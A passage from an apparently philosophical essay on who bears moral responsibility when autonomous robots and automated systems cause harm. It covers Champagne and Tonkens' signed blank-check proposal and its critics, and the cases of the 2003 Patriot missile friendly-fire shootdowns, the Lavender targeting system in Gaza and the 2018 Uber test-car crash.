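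The proposal's main precedent is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what her officers do even when nobody can trace their actions to her. The comparison is imperfect because a captain can train, watch and discipline her crew. A court can also punish the officer who acted, so she rarely has to be punished in place of something that feels nothing, as a person answering for a machine would.

Champagne and Tonkens say the army should not deploy the machines if nobody is willing to sign. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to halt development. The blank check therefore also constrains deployment, but less strictly than Sparrow's ban, because a signature satisfies it. A cynic might object that a new volunteer would come forward after every massacre. Champagne and Tonkens reply that repeated disasters should make people less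 willing to sign, and that anyone so pessimistic about human nature should not expect a ban to hold either.

Ten years later, Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extended the proposal from weapons to all autonomous robots. The signer is whoever switches the robot on. Some philosophers think that people are to blame only for what they cause. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would not have been switched on, and the harm would not have happened, if nobody had vouched for it, so the signer made the robot's actions possible despite being unable to steer it.

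The proposal covers only machines that choose their own ends and feel nothing. In 2013, Champagne and Tonkens wrote that no existing military robot qualified, because humans were still responsible for programming it or switching it on. In 2023, they added that if anyone can connect a particular person to a particular act of the robot, even in the weak way that Himmelreich describes, the robot was not truly autonomous and ordinary blame is enough. But Himmelreich connects the commander to the bombing through her decision to send the weapon, and somebody makes that decision for every weapon. If that connection counts, no machine in use needs someone to accept responsibility for it in advance. If it doesn't count, the connection between the machine's acts and the person who accepts responsibility seems no stronger, since it also depends on the decision to switch the machine on.

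### Five ways to choose whom to blame

Champagne and Tonkens defend the blank check by comparing it with its rivals. They ask whether the responsible person comes forward or is someone others pick, and whether this happens before or after the harm. This gives four options:

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person comes forward | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others pick the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

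A fifth option, pretence, is outside the table because it puts the blame on the robot.

Some people would treat robots as if they cared about blame, because robots now take part in social life and people already know how to blame and punish one another. Champagne and Tonkens object that engineers built these machines and know that they feel nothing. If a society may ignore that fact because it is inconvenient, it could also abolish illiteracy by deciding that illiterate people are not people. In 1386 the town of Falaise dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a new suit of men's clothes and hanged it. The spectators may have been satisfied, but it would be odd to call this justice, particularly if the pig's owner went unpunished. Fining a company differs from punishing a robot because real people lose money.

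Framing someone means choosing them in advance to bear responsibility without their consent. Champagne and Tonkens consider this unjust even if the robot never hurts anyone, because the choice is arbitrary. They make an exception for jobs whose duties include answering for a robot, since whoever takes the job accepts those duties. A law that names a responsible party in advance, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, would therefore be framing only if that party had never agreed to the role.

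A scapegoat is someone others pick after the crime. The argument is that if the robot really made its own decision, even an all-knowing detective could find no direct link between the accused and the crime. Even if everyone tacitly agrees to live under a society's laws, that doesn't explain why the law should pick this person and not another.

Martyrs offer to take the blame after the harm has happened. Champagne and Tonkens compare them to a Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. A decent community would refuse the offer, even if accepting it would calm an angry crowd. Sometimes no martyr will come forward, whereas a rule that someone must sign to accept responsibility before a robot is switched on guarantees at least one person to blame for every harm.

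### A delivery robot with and without a signature

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot that is autonomous in this demanding sense. It sets some of its own goals, and nobody can predict or steer its particular choices. The company tests it thoroughly, but the robot later leaves the pavement to save time, runs into a pedestrian and kills him.

In one version of the story, Anna, the company's head of operations, announced before she switched the robot on that she would answer for anything it did. Nobody pressured her, and she knew that the robot might hurt someone in a way no one had thought of. The family knows at once whom to confront. If Champagne and Tonkens are right, the community may blame and punish her, although she had no say in what the robot decided.

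In the other version Anna switched the robot on but made no announcement. The four rivals might then look like this:

- **Framing:** Before the launch, the directors entered a technician, Ben, in a register as the person responsible, without telling him.
- **Scapegoating:** The register was empty, but after the death the newspapers discover that Ben was on shift and demand his arrest.
- **Martyrdom:** Anna is horrified by the death and asks a court to punish her.
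- **Pretence:** The court finds the robot guilty and orders the police to crush it in public.

Champagne and Tonkens would reject all four. Ben never agreed to anything, the robot feels nothing, and Anna made her offer too late. They accept that only someone who volunteered beforehand can rightly bear the blame, so if nobody volunteered before the robot killed someone, nobody can justly be blamed. The family can still receive money, but Champagne and Tonkens think a system that only compensates victims would bypass justice.

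Anna ran the same tests and took the same risk in both versions, yet under the proposal she deserves punishment only if she signed, which was the more conscientious thing to do. If signing is optional, a sensible manager will launch the robot without signing. Anna also pushed the "on" button in both versions, and Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that whoever does so bears quite a bit of the blame.

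The proposal avoids part of this problem by making the signature compulsory, on the grounds that a community cannot permit irresponsible "press and runs". But once this rule exists, anyone who launches an unsigned robot breaks it, and people can blame her for that in the ordinary way. There is then nobody to blame mostly in cases where the robot was already on the streets when the rule came in.

### Whether signing makes robots safer

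Champagne and Tonkens claim that only the blank check, in which a person accepts responsibility in advance, works as a deterrent. A person who faces punishment for a robot's misdeeds has a reason to test it for as long as possible, and to leave it switched off if she still has doubts. If people instead pretend that the robot is responsible, attention goes to the robot. People who frame someone else expect to escape blame. Scapegoats and martyrs take the blame only after the harm has happened.

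If the last point were right, criminal courts could not deter either, since they also act only after the harm. They deter because people expect them to act. A manager who thinks the public will blame her for any accident has a reason to be careful whether or not she has signed anything. Scapegoating deters badly because people cannot predict who will be blamed, so nobody in particular has much reason to take care. A signature fixes this, but so does a law that names the responsible party. Unlike such a law, requiring a signature also lets the person refuse, in which case the robot stays off.

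Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a stricter version of the blank check for autonomous weapons, which they call a "moral gambit" and which Chomanski (2023) examines in *A Moral Bind?*. The people who design, develop or deploy a weapon accept responsibility for its unforeseeable actions while hoping that nothing goes wrong. Each must accept it willingly, whereas under the original blank check the responsibility could simply come with a person's position.

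Taddeo and Blanchard add several conditions. People must be able to understand how the weapon's software reaches its results, and someone must assess how predictable it is. Those who decide to use it must know the technology well and weigh the risks against the benefits. The armed forces need procedures for finding mistakes, making amends and auditing the whole process. Even then, the two philosophers would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal one an officer would be gambling with other people's lives. This rules out Sparrow's aircraft, the case that prompted the blank check. The reason is hard to limit to weapons, since a company that puts a robot on the pavement also risks other people's lives, though the risk is much lower.

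Chomanski doubts that an army would hold anyone to account for losing the gambit, and has similar doubts about the blank check. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, and its investigation found no violation of law. In December the defence secretary approved a recommendation from two senior commanders to punish nobody. The drone was not autonomous, so finding the people responsible should have been comparatively easy. Citing an Amnesty International report, Chomanski blames the incentives of American commanders, who decide whether a case goes to trial and have little reason to pursue one that might call their own conduct into question.

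Champagne and Tonkens concede that powerful people often escape punishment, but answer that a blank check at least identifies the right person to blame. That has some value for a family looking for an explanation, but it does less for deterrence, which depends on the signer expecting consequences.

If the threat were credible, Chomanski would expect it to make officials too cautious, because they get the blame for approving something harmful but not for delaying something useful. In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the team at the American drug regulator that reviewed the first insulin made by gene splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.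 A manager in Anna's position might likewise keep a life-saving machine in storage.

Champagne and Tonkens respond that people can use less autonomous robots instead, which may offer most or all of the benefits. This is plausible for parcel delivery, but less so where people want the machine because it is autonomous, as Sparrow thought armies would.

### Whether consent can replace fault

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that Anna's announcement would not make her blameworthy. Blame differs from sadness or disappointment, he says, because it registers a moral fault. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A commander who had good reason to use a weapon and took every precaution may be equally faultless when it kills the wrong people. If so, nobody can fittingly blame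 her, whatever she signed, just as nobody becomes worthy of hate by declaring that they are. If she was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that an indirect fault, accepted by consent, is enough, "especially when it is the only kind of fault available". This is weak, since the lack of a real fault does not make a substitute real. Their stronger argument is that the signer knew the robot might cause harm, and so could be accused of negligence or of taking undue risk. But negligence is an ordinary fault and would exist without the signature. They also count Santoni de Sio and Mecacci as allies, because those two would hold a well-trained commander culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system. That fault also lies in the decision to deploy and does not depend on a signature.

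Strict liability allows courts to convict people without proof of fault. Kiener asks whether a commander could volunteer for it. Strict liability offences are usually minor, carry little stigma, and place the burden on whoever benefits most from the activity, whereas a massacre is a serious crime and the commander is not the main beneficiary of the war. Her consent would make the burden fairer if she had a real choice. But Kiener argues that the more freely she can refuse, the less certain it is that anyone will be responsible.

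This second objection is weaker than the one about fault. If no robot may run without a signature, a robot that nobody signs for stays switched off, so it causes no harm for anyone to answer for.

### Answering for a harm afterwards

Kiener agrees that people can take on responsibility by an act of will, but he thinks this responsibility has to be answerability, not blame. An answerable person has to explain the harm to the victims, and may also have to apologise, ask how they are, and make sure the harm does not happen again. People can accept these obligations after the harm as well as before it.

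Kiener models his argument on David Owens's account of promising. Someone who receives a promise gains control over an obligation, because she can insist on it or release the other person from it. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in holding such control and in being able to give it to others. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation that they can demand or waive. This control gives them a say in what happens next, whereas an insurance company may just file their case as damage. Someone still has to take on the obligation, because the victims' interest does not create it by itself, just as a man's wish that his neighbour were obliged to paint his house does not oblige the neighbour to do so.

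Only people who were involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way, and it means most from those who were close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. An offer from an unconnected stranger might insult the victims. This rules out the celebrity but not Anna, even in the version where she signed nothing. She can tell the family what the company tested, why she launched the robot and what she will change.

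The argument against martyrs concerns people who ask for punishment, so it does not apply to this proposal. Champagne and Tonkens add that an apology would fall short of blame and so would not fix anything. That assumes the family wants only blame, when they may also want an explanation from someone who owes them one.

David Enoch, whom Champagne and Tonkens quote, gives the example of a parent whose teenage son commits a crime that she neither encouraged nor caused by bad parenting. People would still think badly of her if she merely pointed out, correctly, that the crime was not hers. Enoch thinks she should in some sense take responsibility, perhaps by apologising for her son, and that people can become responsible by taking responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the example works only because it is already settled who the parent is, and robots have no parents. If a stranger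 asked to answer for the boy, the offer would seem intrusive.

But robots have owners and operators, and Anna's connection to the robot was as clear before the accident as a parent's to a child. Parents do not sign a promise to answer for their children's future crimes either. In Enoch's example, the parent apologises and nobody suggests jailing her, so the example supports answerability after the harm but not blame.

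Kiener considers it virtuous to take responsibility, and obligatory in at least some cases where the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. He admits that people may still stay silent, so the responsibility gap may narrow without closing. Employers could reduce this risk by making answerability a condition of certain jobs. Employees would then agree in advance to explain whatever harm occurs, but not to be punished for it.

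### When many people are already answerable

In 2022 Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that nobody is responsible for the harm some AI systems cause. In 2024 he argued that many people are answerable for such harm whether or not they volunteer. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not require fault. A person is answerable if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, so he must answer to the child's parents, even if he can say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

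The argument borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A father who had a reason to take his children to the beach today, and did not, now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, Kiener says, the driver's duty to prevent accidents continues to bind him after his precautions fail. He must do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Dismissing the death as bad luck would show them disrespect. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

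With AI, more people meet the conditions. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes an autonomous car speed up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. (Dan is a doubtful example of a faultless person, since the poor grip did not concern him.)

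Kiener holds both of them answerable for the whole crash. He rejects the idea that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people become involved. Anyone who contributed to an accident, even slightly, is answerable, including testers, regulators and interface designers. The size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom the family should approach first.

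If this is right, Anna and the engineers were answerable for the pedestrian's death even without a signature accepting responsibility in advance, because they all contributed to it and had a duty to guard against accidents. If the objection about fault holds, a signature also cannot make anyone blameworthy.

Taking responsibility could still help the family, who might otherwise hear from one department after another that it had played only a small part. Kiener suggested in 2022 that even people who deny responsibility gaps could see taking responsibility as a transfer, in which one person becomes the main holder of a responsibility that was unclear or spread thinly across a group. The company could arrange this before the launch. If it has not, Anna can still take responsibility the day after the death, though how much she can explain will depend on what the robot recorded.

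## The 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns and the Lavender target lists in Gaza

Sparrow's aircraft and Anna's delivery robot set some of their own goals, but two real military systems did not. The American Patriot missile system applies rules that engineers wrote, and Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system, reportedly gave people scores. Humans were formally in charge of both, so step 3, the claim that no human is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does, should not apply to either. Yet when Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed three airmen, the American military announced that it would discipline nobody.

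### What a Patriot crew decides

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its software classifies each object the radar detects as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile, and shows it as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

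Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts the history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode.

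During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to manage the interception step by step. The army was very pleased with the results, but they were worse than it thought. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, official statistics showed that the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a report for Congress put the figure below 9 per cent. Even so, the army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. He raised them with the people who developed the system and its training, without success.

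### The Tornado on 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

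The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers with a code, and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes an account in which a twenty-two-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, made the decision.

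The software made its mistake because the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They were based on the many models available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But *Meaning-less Human Control* points out that a system with a narrow profile is more likely to miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from another angle.

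The crew could check very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. (The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's isolation rather than to the machine.) Coalition aircraft used both encrypted and unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's encrypted system worked, but the Tornado's did not, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for flying without IFF but could use them only if they knew that it had failed.

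The software already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so an unanswered query could not independently confirm that the symbol was right.

The Board listed eight contributory factors: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) gives a simpler explanation from the American inquiry. Officials at US Central Command, which oversaw the war, traced the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. Investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the military had not charged or disciplined anyone.

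### The F/A-18 on 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but added a human check. Hawley says they kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything could fire.

Eleven days after the first accident, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and a battery in that mode fires as soon as it has a target and a ready launcher. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found no ballistic missile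 and homed in on White's aircraft.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. A battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, then also detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading towards the battery. Each report made everyone else more confident that it was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of a news story and so a weak source, quotes the investigators as saying that the centre broke procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status". That would fit Hawley's version of the order.

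The difference matters for responsibility. If the Post's report is right, someone decided to fire and was wrong about the target, but if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. In Hawley's account, a human gave an order that commanders had added as a safeguard, and the machine was in a state in which that order was enough to launch.

An army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interception after the launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that in both accidents the crews did what the army had trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so either the reprimand was never issued or she did not count it as discipline.

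Danaher predicted that people would want to punish someone for such a death. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told the Post that he did not hold "these young men responsible". This is one man's view of the crews, and he did not comment on the officers who had chosen the mode.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than its record justifies, and so to stop looking for signs that it is wrong. Psychologists usually describe it as a weakness of the operator. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is dull, and people do it badly. The general in charge of the army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

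Trust in the Patriot, though, was also policy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights through the same airspace.

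That ratio is dangerous because even a very accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false even though it classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. The actual record was not so different, since two of the Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew that trusted the system because it was almost always right would have trusted its alarms too much.

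The Board also found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had revealed the problem long before, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

Trusting machines less does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* treats this as a case of too little trust, because the ship's instruments displayed the airliner's flight correctly and the operators disregarded them. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which takes training and information that the Patriot crews lacked.

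Giving humans more control can also weaken a defence. After White's death, Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without the Air Force's permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule took the Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriots had stopped eight of the nine missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth, and none of the nine killed anyone or did any damage.

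### What is known about Lavender

The RAF published its board of inquiry's records, but no such records are public for Lavender, and the most important claims about it come from anonymous intelligence officers. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) presented their accounts on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement to the Guardian.

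| | Anonymous officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 as a possible militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| What it produces | A list of as many as 37,000 potential targets at one point | Information on militants, not a list of people whom the army may attack |
| Known error rate | About 10 per cent | No figure |
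| Human review | About 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man | An independent examination by an analyst, and a separate assessment of each strike |

The two sides agree that the system exists and that intelligence staff used it. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman publicly defended using it to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides dispute almost everything else in the table. Fortune (2024) said that it could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

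The IDF says that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Some of what each side says could be true, because a directive can exist without anyone having time to follow it. But they directly contradict each other on whether thorough checks were required. According to the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, and did not require them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

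According to Ynetnews's sources, the 90 per cent accuracy figure comes from a random sample that the intelligence unit checked before the army approved extensive use of the system. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The figure does not show how many of them the army attacked.

Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes. It would have removed women, but a man whom Lavender had wrongly rated as a militant would still have passed. As with the Tornado's silent IFF, the human checked something that could not show whether the machine was wrong.

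If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army chose to spend so little time on each name. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, the same list would take one person around 18 working years, or a team of 40 about half a year. That is a lot of staff time in wartime, but an army could provide it. One officer described constant pressure to supply more targets, which explains the haste better than the limits of human attention. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had one minute because an attacking missile would have hit by then.

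### What the two cases do to step 3

Neither system had goals of its own, and neither made the decision to attack entirely by itself, except possibly the Patriot battery that fired on White. If Sparrow's test is whether a machine acts on something like its own values, both systems are at the bottom of his scale of autonomy, and whoever uses them is responsible.

Humans are responsible for the Lavender strikes on either account, though the accounts differ on which humans and for what. If the officers are right, a commander knew that about one name in ten was wrong and let his staff approve the names almost unread. He foresaw the errors and controlled how much checking took place. In its own statement, the military says a commander should be judged by the information he had before a strike, and by that standard, knowing the error rate would count against him. If the military is right, an analyst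 examined each target and a commander assessed each strike, so they are responsible for the result.

The Patriot deaths are harder. Many people contributed, and nearly all of them had something to say in their defence:

| Who | What they contributed to the Tornado's loss | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Those who set the criteria | A missile profile that fitted a landing aircraft | A narrow profile might miss a real missile |
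| Those who trained the crews | The habit of firing early and trusting the system | A heavy missile attack would leave no time for doubt |
| Those who deployed the battery | A crew without its communications equipment | The troops needed protection before it arrived |
| Airspace planners | A route that ignored the Patriots' positions | Aircraft with working IFF would be safe on it |
| Those who built and serviced the Tornado's IFF | A fault that the cockpit did not show | The equipment passed its check before take-off |
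| The crew | The launch | They followed the rules and had a minute |

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it can be difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. The problem can arise without computers, as it did in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, but automation makes it worse. The lieutenant in Kuwait made only the last part of a judgement that an officer identifying an aircraft through binoculars would make alone. The people who wrote the criteria had settled most of the question long before, without knowing where the battery would be or what would fly past it.

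The human at the controls lacked what he needed to make the decision well, and the people who could have improved it were not there. Step 3 is therefore wrong to attribute the difficulty to the machine taking a decision away from humans. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the case is a control misalignment. Tracing also fails, because no single person understood both the machine's weaknesses and the situation it was in.

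It is also likely that someone was to blame. "No negligence on the part of the crew" applies only to the crew. Hawley had warned the army's developers in 1992, operational tests after the Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident, and exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF. Some senior people knew, or should have known, that a crew with little training would not catch the machine's errors. Hawley blames "the Army" without naming anyone. He may be right that the fault lay in habits that no single officer created, but reaching that conclusion requires first looking for such an officer.

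The deployment constraint would have stopped neither system, since before the war each had an identifiable human who would approve each attack or could halt it. Hawley has seen officials accept a "warm body" at the control station as proof of human control. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. If he is right, a rule that requires only human approval will permit the same arrangements that killed White and the Tornado's crew. The rule would also have to require that the human can learn enough in the time available to detect a mistake.

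### Miller on joint responsibility

One reply to the problem of many hands is that several people can share responsibility. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, holds that people who act together are jointly responsible for what they do. On this view, each member is responsible for the action they perform with the others, and the group is not a separate entity that bears the responsibility.

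His example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone films the man from several angles, and analysts study the pictures and judge that the soldier was right. A commander then gives the order, and an operator fires. None of them kills the man alone, but all of them are jointly morally responsible for killing him. Each is also responsible for his or her own part, the analysts for the identification, the operator for pulling the trigger, and the commander for connecting the two.

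Miller applies this to weapons with more autonomy. He imagines a warship attacked by so many aircraft that only a machine can choose targets fast enough, though the crew can override it. The commanders who decided to use the machine are jointly responsible for its results, and an operator who should have overridden it but did not is also responsible. He mentions the risk that the machine will mistake an ally's aircraft for an enemy's. In Kuwait, the software similarly mistook an ally's aircraft for a missile. He concludes that unpredictable weapons leave no gap in moral responsibility, even if they leave a legal one. Politicians and commanders who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the resulting unjust harm, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility.

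The account works well for Lavender. In the properly run system Miller describes, the machine proposes a target and an analyst then verifies it with fresh evidence, such as close-up images of what the person is doing. An analyst who spends 20 seconds confirming that the person is a man hasn't verified the target, and a commander who told him to skip the verification is jointly responsible.

The Tornado case fits less easily, because most of the people in the table did not act together. The airspace planners did not take the Patriots' positions into account, and the Board named a breakdown in planning and communication among the causes. It is strange to call a failure to coordinate a joint action. Miller can answer that people may also be jointly responsible for omissions, and that planners and air defence officers had a joint duty to coordinate. That seems right if some institution had given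 them the duty before the accident, since it could not be assigned afterwards. He thinks institutions should attach joint responsibilities to military roles in advance, so that the holders can later face discipline or pay costs.

Miller and Hawley also disagree about training. Miller writes that it ought to be possible to train analysts not to rely too much on a machine's choice of target. Hawley spent decades on that problem and is no longer sure what would count as adequate training for supervising such a machine. If Hawley is right, many operators who fail to override a machine will have an excuse, and more of the joint responsibility will fall on those who put them in that position.

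### Taylor, Wood and the decision to deploy

Isaac Taylor's "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence" explores how to attribute responsibility in war. In a short reply, Wood (2024) praises the philosophy but warns against losing sight of how armies work. He argues that at least one human will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon, even an autonomous one, and for the consequences.

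Wood is right that people decide where armies deploy. An officer orders a Patriot battery to its position, and the army keeps records of its orders. This counts against any suggestion that the software was really responsible for the deaths in 2003, and it gives the families a place to start in finding out who was.

Wood goes too far in extending this responsibility to everything that follows. The Tornado would probably have landed safely if its IFF had not lost power, and the officer who sent the battery to Kuwait did not design the IFF or the cockpit warnings. He may owe the families an explanation of why the battery was there without its communications equipment, but he does not seem to deserve blame for the power failure.

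It is also not always obvious who is responsible. Deploying the Patriot battery involved several decisions by different people: to send it, to send it before its equipment, to use automatic mode, and to put a new lieutenant in charge of the screen. With Lavender, the officers attribute the sweeping approval to "the army", and the military denies that its analysts could skip the checks. An outsider can be sure that some human set the rule for reviewing names without knowing who.

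The second Patriot accident best supports Wood's argument. After the Tornado's loss, commanders knew the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and they still left the batteries in automatic mode. Whoever made that choice had more time than the lieutenant and could have made sure the tactical director understood what "ready" would do. That person might have had a good defense, since Iraqi missiles were still a threat and a slower mode could have let one through. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and its published summary explained what the operators had believed but not why the system had misled them.

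## Two fatal crashes with a human at the wheel, Uber in 2018 and Tesla in 2019

The American military disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns. When an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat. When a Tesla killed a woman in Florida a year later, a jury divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. In both crashes, the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be watching the road but was not.

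### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat, alone in the car.

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, had the driving system's data as well as video from inside and outside the car. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. From then on the sensors tracked her continuously, but the software kept changing its classification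 of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | None, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
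| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changes mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object, with no past movement from which to predict her path. Instead, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. For about four seconds, while Herzberg walked across the road, none of its predictions put her in front of the car.

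The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it had continuously recognised as a pedestrian. Uber knew about this hazard and left it to its operators, whom it trained to look out for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

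### The second without braking

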